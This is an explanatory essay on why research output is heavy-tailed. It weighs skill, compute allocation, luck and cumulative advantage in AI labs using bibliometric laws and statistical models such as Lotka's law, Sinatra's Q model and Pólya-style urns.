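# Heavy-tailed researcher productivity: skill, compute and the value of each experiment

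## Two explanations for the same unequal output

Research productivity, the quantity of useful results a researcher produces in a given period, varies greatly among people who do the same job. In science generally, and by many accounts in artificial intelligence (AI), a small share of researchers produces a large share of the results. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height, which never differs tenfold between adults.

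Unequal output is hard to interpret in AI because researchers test their ideas on expensive computer chips, and their employers decide how many chips each person may use. Someone with a long list of results may get more out of each experiment than colleagues do, or may simply have had more experiments to run. The list alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters for how a lab divides its chips. If the most productive researchers get more from each experiment, a lab that spread its chips evenly would lose results. But the lab may be holding back people who would do just as well with more chips, if the most productive researchers mostly have more of them.

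### What an experiment is and what it costs

In most AI experiments, the researcher takes a model that already works, changes one thing about its design or training data, trains the changed version, and compares its scores with those of the original. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company Hugging Face's account of how it built a small language model named SmolLM3, describes a typical test. The team trained a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), or roughly 300 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). The team then measured how well the model predicted text and how many questions it answered correctly on standard sets about science, common sense and general knowledge.

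Reasoning does not replace experiments. Hugging Face notes, for instance, that training on a large archive of scientific papers does not make models better in practice and can make small ones worse, even though the archive sounds like ideal training material. The team ran more than 100 such experiments. Together with debugging, they used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 per H100-hour for mid-October. At that price, a single experiment would cost about $800, and all the experiments and debugging about $440,000.

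That was a small model, and the largest companies spend billions. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and other work, such as generating artificial training data. The relevant part here is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to serve users or train a final model.

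Even budgets of this size cover a tiny part of what researchers could try. Suppose a model's design involves twenty yes-or-no choices, which gives just over a million combinations. At 300 GPU-hours each, testing them all would take about 315 million GPU-hours, nearly 2,000 times what the SmolLM3 team used for experiments and debugging. Changes also interact, so testing each one alone doesn't show how they will work together. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, but one that helps needs a longer or larger test, and so more compute, before anyone can rely on it.

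For these reasons, several researchers at leading AI companies expect the pace of AI progress to depend more on compute than on ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them about a scenario in which their companies had 900 times as much thinking power, and concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. Labs cannot always rent more compute, so someone in each lab has to decide whose experiments run. In early 2026, on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

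### The accounting identity

A researcher's output is the product of two numbers:

output = GPU-hours received × useful results per GPU-hour

The second number is the researcher's yield, which is output divided by GPU-hours. This makes the equation true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, but we can use it to split any gap in output into a gap in compute and a gap in yield.

Researchers A and B work at the same lab. A has ten useful results from 10,000 GPU-hours, and B has two from 2,000. Both got one result per 1,000 GPU-hours, so the difference in compute explains the entire fivefold gap in output. If B also had 10,000 GPU-hours and still produced two results, the gap would be the same, but B's yield, or results per GPU-hour, would be a fifth of A's and would explain all of it. In intermediate cases, compute and yield each explain part of the gap.

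| B's GPU-hours | B's results per 1,000 GPU-hours | A's advantage in compute | A's advantage in yield | A's advantage in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 5× | 1× | 5× |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 2× | 2.5× | 5× |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1× | 5× | 5× |

An outsider who sees only the results, ten against two, cannot tell which row is correct. This is a weakness of using a researcher's track record to predict future results, because publication lists and reputations seldom show what resources went into past ones.

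### Average and marginal return

Yield is an average over all the GPU-hours a researcher has used. A manager with spare chips needs to know the marginal return, which is the extra result from giving the same researcher one more GPU-hour. The two differ whenever researchers run their most promising experiments first, because each further block of compute then goes to a weaker idea.

Suppose A's results are proportional to the square root of A's GPU-hours, and 10,000 GPU-hours produce ten results. A's average yield is then one result per 1,000 GPU-hours, but another 1,000 would add only about half a result. A manager who used the average to predict the benefit of those extra hours would overestimate it by a factor of about two.

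Under the same assumption, A would have produced about 4.5 results with only 2,000 GPU-hours, while B produced two. So B is less productive than A with the same compute, even though their yields are equal. Yield overstates the productivity of researchers with small budgets, because they spend their few GPU-hours on their best ideas.

Comparing yields can also favor the researcher with more compute. If an important result requires a single test of 3,000 GPU-hours, nobody with only 2,000 can get it, however able they are. The comparison is fair only between people who had similar amounts of compute. When one had 10,000 GPU-hours and the other 2,000, it depends on how quickly returns diminish.

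### What skill means here

The skill most relevant to yield is research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, uses the term in much this sense and distinguishes it from coding, which speeds up carrying out experiments that have already been chosen. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* divides it into strategic taste (choosing what to pursue) and tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it).

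*TasteVal*, a test of research taste (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), includes a sample problem that illustrates the tactical kind of taste. The researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of raw web pages in nine languages. The pool holds about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet each language counts equally in the final score. The researcher could start by repeating the scarce Zulu text, filtering out spam, or adjusting the training settings, and each attempt uses part of a budget of 40 GPU-hours. Someone who guesses well which of these matters most will have a better model when the budget runs out, even with no advantage in programming or hardware.

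Researchers with poor taste waste compute even when their work is careful. A flawless experiment on a design choice that doesn't matter uses as many GPU-hours as one on a choice that does.

### Skill as a multiplier on compute or on output

There are two natural ways to put skill into a formula, and people who discuss star researchers often mix them up. In both, *c* is the number of GPU-hours, *f*(*c*) is the results an ordinary researcher gets from them, and *q* is skill, with *q* = 1 for the ordinary researcher.

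Skill may act on the compute:

output = *f*(*q* × *c*)

Here a researcher with *q* = 2 gets from each GPU-hour what an ordinary colleague gets from two, so doubling someone's skill has the same effect as doubling their chips. The compute multiplier expresses skill this way, as how many times less compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach some score and a rival needs 20, Jaffe and Sherburn assign the rival a compute multiplier of 2. Their experiments run one at a time on one chip, so needing less compute also saves time. A researcher who runs experiments in sequence can learn from each before designing the next, so this saving is not quite equivalent to having twice as many chips at once.

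Alternatively, skill may act on the results:

output = *q* × *f*(*c*)

A researcher with *q* = 2 now produces twice as much as an ordinary colleague with the same GPU-hours. This factor of two is the output multiplier, which is how many times better one researcher's result is than another's for the same compute.

The two numbers can describe the same pair of people and still look very different. Suppose that results follow a power law, *f*(*c*) = *c*^*a*, where an exponent *a* below 1 means diminishing returns. Give one researcher a compute multiplier of *m*. Then

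*f*(*m* × *c*) = (*m* × *c*)^*a* = *m*^*a* × *c*^*a* = *m*^*a* × *f*(*c*)

so a compute multiplier of *m* is the same thing as an output multiplier of *m*^*a*. With *a* = 1 they coincide. With *a* = 0.5, the square-root case, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (the figure that Jaffe and Sherburn report for the best AI model against human experts) equals an output multiplier of about 1.5. With *a* = 0.3 it shrinks to about 1.3.

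When returns diminish, converting an output multiplier to a compute multiplier gives a larger number. In the square-root case, a researcher who produces five times as much from the same compute has a compute multiplier of 25. This applies to A and B if both had 10,000 GPU-hours. If B had only 2,000, the square-root assumption gives A an output multiplier of about 2.2 and a compute multiplier of 5, even though their yields are identical. "Five times better" could therefore mean several things, and a claim about a star researcher's worth is hard to assess without knowing which multiplier it refers to and how steeply returns diminish.

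If *f* is a power law, the two formulas differ only in how they measure skill. Otherwise they can predict different output. Suppose *f* levels off, so that beyond some point extra compute adds nothing to an ordinary researcher's output. If skill multiplies compute, a less skilled researcher with enough chips can still catch up with the best, but if skill multiplies output, no number of chips will close the gap, and most people can't achieve some results at any budget.

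### Skill, allocation, luck and loops

A might have ten results and B two because A is more skilled. In that case, A has better taste and would stay ahead if both had the same compute. The difference might instead come from how compute was allocated. In that case, a manager gave A more GPU-hours, perhaps because of seniority or because A's project was urgent, and B would have done as well with the same budget.

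Luck could also explain much of the difference, since the numbers of experiments are small. If every experiment used 300 GPU-hours and succeeded three times in ten, whoever designed it, B's 2,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about seven. B would get no results roughly one time in twelve, and four or more roughly one time in eight. B's measured yield could therefore be zero or double A's even if the two were equally skilled.

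These causes also reinforce one another. A lucky early result improves a researcher's track record, which brings more GPU-hours, which lead to further results. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and it works through attention as well as resources. Compute may even build skill. Hugging Face describes training language models as something people learn by doing, in which teams that train more often improve faster. If that holds for individuals, a researcher who received extra chips for no good reason may, after a few years, have become skilled enough to justify them.

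Skill can in turn attract compute, which makes the accounting identity easy to misread. A lab that wanted as many results as possible would keep moving GPU-hours to whoever had the highest marginal return until everyone's marginal return was equal. Under a power law, the marginal return is *a* times the yield, so if *a* is the same for everyone, yields would be equal too. A and B, who each produce one result per 1,000 GPU-hours, could therefore just as well be researchers of very different skill in a lab that had divided its compute to maximize results as equally skilled researchers with unequal budgets. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases where compute changed for reasons unrelated to skill, or tests that give everyone the same budget.

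## How concentrated research output is

Measurements of unequal output in science go back a century. Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted the entries beside every name beginning with A or B in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916. Of the 6,891 chemists, 3,991 had one paper, 1,059 had two and 493 had three, while the biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. Lotka then repeated the count with a short history of physics up to 1900 that included only outstanding contributions. The share of people with a single entry was almost the same in both sources, at 57.9% of the chemists and 59.2% of the 1,325 physicists.

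### Lotka's law

In both sources, the number of people with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one paper. Researchers now call this Lotka's law. The shares must add up to 100%, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to π²/6, so the share of authors with one paper is 6/π², or about 60.8%. For 1,000 authors, the law gives these numbers:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they write in total |
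|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608 | 608 |
| 2 | 152 | 304 |
| 3 | 68 | 203 |
| 5 | 24 | 122 |
| 10 | 6 | 61 |

The last column shrinks so slowly that if the table went on forever, the total number of papers would have no limit. The law therefore has to break down somewhere, and the share of papers that the top authors write depends on where, so it is safer to count that share directly. In Lotka's chemistry data, the most productive 1% of authors wrote about 16% of the papers, and the most productive 10% wrote about 53%.

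### Price's law

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a much stronger rule, that a group of authors equal in number to the square root of a field's total writes half of its papers. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 people would write half the papers. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) presents the rule as a consequence of Lotka's law, but it follows only if the most productive author has an enormous number of papers.

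To see why, suppose that a field has *A* authors and that the most productive one has *N* papers. Under Lotka's law, the number of papers by authors with up to *n* papers each is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is approximately ln *n* + 0.58. This sum reaches half of its full value, the value at *n* = *N*, when *n* is about 0.75 × √*N*. Roughly 0.81 × *A*/√*N* authors have more papers than that, and this number equals √*A* only if *N* is about two-thirds of *A*. For that to hold in Lotka's sample of chemists, the most productive chemist would have needed about 4,500 papers.

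Under Price's law, half of all papers come from a group the size of the square root of the number of authors. The law fails on the data behind Lotka's law, which cover 6,891 chemists. The square root of 6,891 is about 83, and the top 83 chemists wrote about 18% of the papers. About 600 chemists wrote half of the papers.

Price's law also fits recent data poorly. In research on online medical consultations, 309 of 14,660 authors wrote 24% of the papers, according to *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies*. Under Price's law, the 121 most productive authors would have written half. In *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems*, Kwiek (2018) cites a study of 17.2 million authors in all fields, in which 5.9% accounted for about 35% of publications. That is about a million people, whereas under Price's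 law just over 4,000 would have accounted for half.

Price's law also depends on where one field ends and another begins. If two fields have 10,000 authors each and the same number of papers, and the law holds in both, 200 people write half of all the papers. But if we treat them as a single field of 20,000 authors, the law gives 141 people.

### The top 1% and the top 10%

Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, measured how concentrated research output was among 152,043 Polish scientists who published 587,558 articles and conference papers between 1992 and 2021. They split the three decades into six-year periods and ranked the scientists within each of 15 fields, giving papers more weight if they appeared in highly cited journals. The top 10% produced between 43.8% and 46.6% of the output in every period. In the latest period, their share ranged from 39.2%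 in neuroscience to 58.1% in pharmacology.

| Source | People counted | Period | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka | 6,891 chemists | 1907–1916 | 16% | 53% |
| Kwiek and Roszka | 93,092 Polish scientists | 2016–2021 | 10.8% | 45.5% |
| Kwiek and Roszka | 1,831 Polish computer scientists | 2016–2021 | 12.0% | 45.0% |
| Kwiek | 2,525 Polish academics (survey) | three years | not given | 44.7% |

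With a 44.7% share, the average member of the top 10% produced 7.3 times as much as the average member of the other 90%. Kwiek and Roszka cite a survey of 17,211 academics in 11 European countries in which the top 10% produced about half of the output, similar to the share in Poland.

Not all of the most productive researchers stay at the top, however. Kwiek and Roszka cite one study in which 66% of the most productive French physicists stayed in the top group over 12 years, and another in which only 35% of top Italian scientists did so over 10 years. So some people reach the top for reasons that do not last, such as a lucky result or a large grant.

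In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) found that 150,608 people, about 1% of the 15.2 million authors in the publication database Scopus, published something in every year from 1996 to 2011. Together, they wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all the papers published in that period.

The 1% of scientists in this group appear as authors on 41.7% of the papers, but a paper with one of them and nine other authors counts in full. They hold about 20% of all author positions, because the 150,608 of them averaged 122.7 papers each and the remaining authors averaged 4.9. The group also consists, by definition, of people with long careers. Many of the others had little time to publish because they left science early or joined it near the end of the period.

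### Computer science and AI

In computer science too, many authors publish only once. *D3* (2022), a dataset of about 6 million papers, has roughly 2.9 million authors, and about half of them (more than 1.4 million) have exactly one paper. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, the share is 57.9%, according to *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022). The share may be higher partly because the field is narrower, since an author with one paper on language may have others on images.

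The same problem makes one of the few studies of AI as a whole hard to use. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, searched a database for "artificial intelligence" and found 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017. They fitted a version of Lotka's law in which the number of authors with *n* papers falls as 1/*n*^2.84 instead of 1/*n*², which would mean about 81% of authors have one paper. This suggests that output in AI is less concentrated than in Lotka's chemistry, but a prolific machine-learning researcher who rarely used the phrase "artificial intelligence" would appear in the sample once or not at all. The Polish figures for computer science are more informative because they include everything a person published in the period.

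Gaps in output between computer science authors appear to be growing. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied publications from 2010 to 2025 and found that nearly all the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors. When each paper is divided equally among its authors, average output per person hardly changed, but people who kept publishing produced more, while a large number of newcomers produced little. Li and colleagues also grouped authors by how much they had published in 2018–2020 and found that differences within the groups had widened by 2025.

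*Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) reports a similar result for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, where the share of authors with more than five submissions rose significantly in 2023. The study assigned each co-authored paper to whichever of its authors had the most papers, which makes output look more concentrated than it is. In 2025 several leading AI conferences, including CVPR and AAAI, limited how many papers one person could submit (*Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, 2025), so future counts may understate how concentrated output is.

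Papers are only a rough measure of progress in AI, and a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun offers a more direct one. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, which brought the time down from 45 minutes to 7.8. It classifies them by type of change rather than by contributor, but it shows why counting records per person could mislead. Individual records cut the time by 5% to 32%, and one came from upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, a standard programming library.

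Later gains were smaller still. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system of the same name lowered the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. In a tally of records, this would count as much as the introduction of Muon, a training algorithm that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a large language model.

These figures all describe public work. Improvements that AI companies keep secret appear in no publication index, so the figures do not show how results are distributed among the researchers inside a company.

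Some AI researchers think important results are more concentrated than papers are. Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher's best five works are what count, and that someone with tens of failed projects a year can still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. Wei gives no data. Even if the field judges people this way, it is a poor guide to yield, because the failed projects also used GPU-hours.

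### Lab heads and co-authors

Most papers have several authors, and there are three common ways to assign credit. Whole counting gives every author one paper, fractional counting divides the paper equally among them, and first-author counting gives it all to the person listed first. Larsen and von Ins (2008), in *Lotka's Law, Co-authorship and Interdisciplinary Publishing*, concluded that whether Lotka's law holds depends partly on the counting method. Kwiek and Roszka used whole counting for their main results and found very similar patterns with fractional counting.

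That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because under both methods a lab head's paper count partly measures the size of the lab. If a professor has ten students who each write two papers a year with the professor as the only co-author, whole counting gives the professor 20 papers and each student two. Fractional counting gives the professor ten and each student one, so the gap is tenfold either way. With money for only five students, the professor would have half as many papers under either method.

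Paper counts can overstate a senior researcher's own output. In his chemistry data, Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author alone, and he noted that Abderhalden had not produced his 346 papers unassisted. The Scientist reported on a study by Elizabeth Wager and colleagues, who looked for authors with at least 25 papers a year in four areas of medicine, and warned that some senior figures demand authorship of papers they had little to do with.

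Counting only first-author papers removes these cases, but it also removes real contributions. A lab head who chose the problem and designed the experiments would get no credit, although these are the skills that make up research taste.

### Papers and citations

On average, researchers who publish more also have a larger proportion of highly cited papers. *How Many Is Too Many?* found this pattern for the 1% most cited papers among researchers who first published between 1981 and 1985. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations had at least one author who published every year.

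Citations are also an imperfect measure, because they partly depend on where a paper appears. Kwiek and Roszka describe a study of 4,532 papers, each published in two journals. The copies in the more prestigious journals received twice as many citations as the identical copies elsewhere. A researcher with better access to prestigious journals would therefore be cited more for work of the same quality.

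### The shape of the tail

Lotka's law is a power law, in which the number of people with a given output falls as a fixed power of that output. Lotka supported it by plotting the data on logarithmic scales, where a power law forms a straight line. But Bensman and Smolinsky (2016) point out in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* that Lotka fitted the chemistry line only to authors with up to 30 papers, which left out about 17% of the papers.

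Lotka's law fits poorly at the high end of the data. It predicts that about 37 of the chemists would have more than 114 papers, but only Abderhalden did. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted the full data much better by adding a factor that halves the predicted number of authors with roughly every 40 additional papers.

The Polish data have a similar shape. Output is clearly heavy-tailed, but the top 1% produce less than they would under a power law. Kwiek and Roszka cite a 2012 paper by O'Boyle and Aguinis for the view that individual performance follows a power law, and say that output is as unequal within the top 10% as among scientists generally. The top 10% produce 45.5% of all output, so the top 1% would then produce 45.5% of that, or 20.7% of the total. Kwiek and Roszka's own figure for the top 1% is 10.8%.

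A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, also has a tail that thins out in this way. It can arise when several factors multiply, as the physicist William Shockley proposed for scientific productivity. Smolinsky compared only two forms of the power law, so the better fit of one does not rule out a lognormal.

Even a perfect fit would not show that performance itself is heavy-tailed, since paper counts also depend on how long people worked and how much help and equipment they had. Lotka wrote that the form of such a distribution "throws little or no light on the underlying physical relations", because so many different phenomena produce it.

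## Three processes that produce a heavy tail: multiplied skills, luck and early advantage

Research output can have a heavy tail even if no researcher is enormously talented. Small differences in several skills can multiply into a large one, a lucky paper can get many times the attention of a typical one, and early success can bring recognition and resources that lead to more success. All three produce similar patterns in publication records.

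### Multiplied skills

In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before for work on the transistor, examined how many papers the staff of large research laboratories published. He argued that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write well, learn from criticism, send the paper to a journal, and persist through revisions. Complete failure at any one of these means no paper, so Shockley multiplied the abilities instead of adding them:

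output = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*₈

If a researcher's output is the product of their abilities at eight steps, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at every step produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). The same researcher would produce only 50% more if the abilities were added instead of multiplied.

*An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces Shockley's publication counts for two American laboratories. At Los Alamos, 161 men published 258 papers in four years. More than a third published nothing, and a small group wrote a large part of the total. At Brookhaven, where Shockley gave each author of a two-author paper half the credit, 100 men published 177 papers.

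Multiplication leads to a lognormal distribution because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(output) = log *f*₁ + log *f*₂ + … + log *f*₈

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities of similar size approximately follows a bell curve. The logarithm of output is such a sum, so output is approximately lognormal. Equal steps in the logarithm are equal ratios in output, so the people above the median are much more spread out than those below it.

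To see how large the effect is, suppose that a researcher is either better than typical at a step (a factor of 1.5) or worse (a factor of 1/1.5), with equal chances and independently for each of the eight steps. A group of 256 researchers would on average look like this:

| Steps at which the researcher is better | Researchers | Output of each | Share of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 25.6 | 5% |
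| 7 | 8 | 11.4 | 19% |
| 6 | 28 | 5.1 | 29% |
| 5 | 56 | 2.3 | 26% |
| 4 | 70 | 1.0 | 14% |
| 3 or fewer | 93 | 0.4 or less | 6% |

The top 10% of this group produce about 41% of the output, even though no two people differ by more than a factor of 2.25 at any single step. Their share is not far below the 45.5% in the Polish data. In a lognormal fitted so that the top 10% produce 45.5%, the top 1% produce about 12%, close to the 10.8% in the Polish data.

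The number of factors needed to fit the data depends on the distribution assumed for each one, so this fit is not evidence that there are eight abilities. It is also not evidence that the factors are abilities at all. Zener assumed that each factor is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, and found that three factors were consistent with all of Shockley's examples based on publication rates. The average of such a factor is half its maximum, so with three factors the average output is an eighth of the highest possible output. At Los Alamos the average was 1.6 papers, which puts the maximum at about 13. Zener suggested that the factors were curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigor, but did not measure any of them.

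*Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) applies the same idea to citations, and conjectures that a paper's quality is a product of several factors. It adds that the argument doesn't explain why the spread isn't ten times larger or smaller. A product of factors explains the shape of the distribution, but identifying the factors requires measurement. One of them could be the number of GPU-hours a researcher receives. In the formula, having 50% more compute gives a researcher the same advantage as being 50% better at choosing problems.

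### Skill and luck in the same paper

Shockley's formula describes differences between people, but the same researcher can write one paper that gets hundreds of citations and another that gets none. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the variation between researchers from the variation among each researcher's papers. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

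Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they published, a pattern they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work in chemistry after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But this timing stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, so it reflects when people published most rather than when they were at their best.

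The rule has exceptions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that it holds for scientists in general but not for tenure-track faculty when their careers are aligned by the year they got tenure. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that scientists tend to publish their most innovative paper, as opposed to their most cited, earlier than chance would predict.

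The simplest explanation for the random-impact rule is that every paper is a ticket in the same lottery, and that productive scientists just hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested this and rejected it. Physicists whose other papers did well also had a more successful best paper, which would not happen if everyone drew from the same distribution. They therefore gave each person a constant, *Q*:

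impact = *Q* × *p*

Here *Q* stays the same throughout a person's career, while *p* is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. With the fitted average for *p*, their typical papers would get about 25, 8 and 4 citations.

Both *Q* and *p* follow lognormal distributions, so their logarithms add up:

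log(impact) = log *Q* + log *p*

Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *p*, with no correlation between them, so the variance of log impact is 0.21 + 0.93 = 1.14. Of this, *p* contributes 82% and *Q* 18%. Compared with the typical number of citations per paper, a physicist one standard deviation above the average in *Q* gets about 1.6 times as many, and a paper one standard deviation above the average in *p* gets about 2.6 times as many.

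Luck matters much less over a whole career, because it averages out. The average of log *p* over *n* papers has a variance of 0.93/*n*, which falls below the variance of log *Q* once someone has five papers. A track record of two or three papers is therefore mostly luck. With 28 papers, roughly the typical number in this sample, *Q*, whatever it consists of, accounts for about 86% of the differences in average log impact.

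*Q* also affects how much a scientist gains from writing more papers. Sinatra and colleagues calculated that a physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 who doubled their number of papers would raise the expected citations of their best paper by only seven. With a *Q* of 10, the gain would be more than 50. If *Q* were purely skill, this would be a reason for a lab to give its best people more experiments to run.

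Although *p* is called luck, it includes everything that varies from one of a person's papers to the next, such as how good the idea was, who worked on it and how popular the subject became. A researcher who made good choices on one project and bad ones on the next would have a high *p* and then a low one, and the model would count both as chance. In a 2016 post for The Scholarly Kitchen, the publishing consultant Phil Davis objected that "random" here only means that the model does not predict which papers will do well.

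The estimated share of luck also depends on the data. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, fitted the same model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books, with data on more than a million scientists. Luck accounted for between 50% and 56% of the variance in every field. Theoretical computer science, the closest of these fields to AI, was at the low end for the sciences, at 51.7%. For physics, their fitted variances imply a share of about 54%, compared with 82% in the earlier study. Janosov and colleagues used a different database and rescaled the citation counts before fitting, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that neither is a reliable estimate of how much luck matters in research generally.

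### Hot streaks

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that a scientist's best papers tend to cluster. Among 20,040 scientists, the two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come one right after the other as they would be in shuffled careers, although the position of the single most cited paper again looked random. If *Q* never changed, the best papers would be scattered at random through the career.

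To explain this, Liu and colleagues let each person's typical impact rise to a higher level for a limited period and then fall back:

typical impact = Γ_H during the streak, Γ_0 at all other times

In this model's fit to real careers, 90% of the scientists had at least one streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. The most common length was around 3.7 years, and the median streak took up a fifth of the career. Streaks started at random points, which is why the position of the best paper looks random on its own.

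Permanent talent cannot explain a temporary rise. Scientists published no more papers than usual during their streaks, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the scientists' creativity had changed. But the number of papers can stay the same while each paper gets more resources. A large grant, a strong collaborator or a newly popular subject could also temporarily raise the citations of several papers in a row.

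For a lab that allocates compute by track record, how long a streak lasts matters more than what causes it. A manager who gives more compute to the researchers with the best results of the past three years will often be choosing people whose streak is about to end.

### Early advantage

Cumulative advantage can produce unequal output even among equally able people. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), observing that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which Mermin quotes in *Proper citation of the Matthew effect* as "To him that hath shall be given". Merton also suggested that a similar principle helps concentrate funding and talent in a few places.

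The usual mathematical version is an urn that contains one ball for each result, marked with the name of the researcher who produced it. In each round, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball with the same name. The chance that the next result goes to researcher *i* is therefore

*n*ᵢ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

where *n*ᵢ is the number of results that researcher *i* already has. Nothing in the formula represents ability.

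Suppose researchers W, X, Y and Z each start with one result. The table shows twelve rounds, using successive pairs of π's decimal digits as the random numbers.

| Rounds completed | W | X | Y | Z | W's chance in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 42% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 56% |

W happened to win the first two rounds, when the urn was small and each new ball changed the odds considerably. By the end, W has nine times as many results as X. Someone ends up with at least nine of the 16 results in about 31% of all runs. If every researcher instead kept a 25% chance in every round, that would happen in about 1% of runs. Most of the inequality therefore comes from early luck changing later chances.

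A real field also gains new members. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon analyzed a version in which each new paper has a fixed probability *α* of being someone's first. Otherwise it goes to an existing author, chosen with probability proportional to the number of papers they already have. In the long run, the number of authors with *n* papers is approximately proportional to 1/*n*^(1 + 1/(1 − *α*)), and the share of authors with exactly one paper is 1/(2 − *α*).

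The chemists whom Lotka counted averaged about 3.3 papers each, so about 30% of the papers were someone's first in the sample. With *α* = 0.3, Simon's model gives these shares:

| Papers per author | Simon's model | Lotka's chemists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The model comes close to the data with a single number and no differences in ability. It is less accurate for the most prolific chemists. It predicts that about ten would have more than 114 papers, when only one did, but that is still closer than the prediction from Lotka's own law.

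### Why output alone cannot separate them

After many rounds, an urn holds so many balls that adding one hardly changes the odds. Each researcher then has a nearly constant chance of getting the next result, and the chances differ widely between people. Someone who saw only the later rounds would conclude that some researchers have a stable advantage in ability.

Seeing every round from the beginning would not help. Suppose that only W and X compete, starting with one result each, and that W gets the next two results and X the one after that. In the urn, the probability of this sequence is

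1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

Now suppose instead that success never feeds on itself, and that W has a fixed skill that wins each round with probability *s*. If every value of *s* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of the same sequence is the average of *s*² × (1 − *s*), which is

1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The two probabilities are equal for every possible sequence, so the account in which people are equally able predicts exactly the same records as the one in which their abilities differ greatly.

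A lognormal distribution of output could come from many multiplied skills or from many rounds of funding. The eight steps in the earlier example could instead be eight yearly decisions about compute. Everyone starts with the same ability and the same budget. Each year, a researcher whose project happens to succeed gets 50% more GPU-hours, and one whose project fails loses a third. After eight years, budgets have the same distribution as output in that table, with one person in 256 at about 26 times the starting level. If output is proportional to compute, it has that distribution too.

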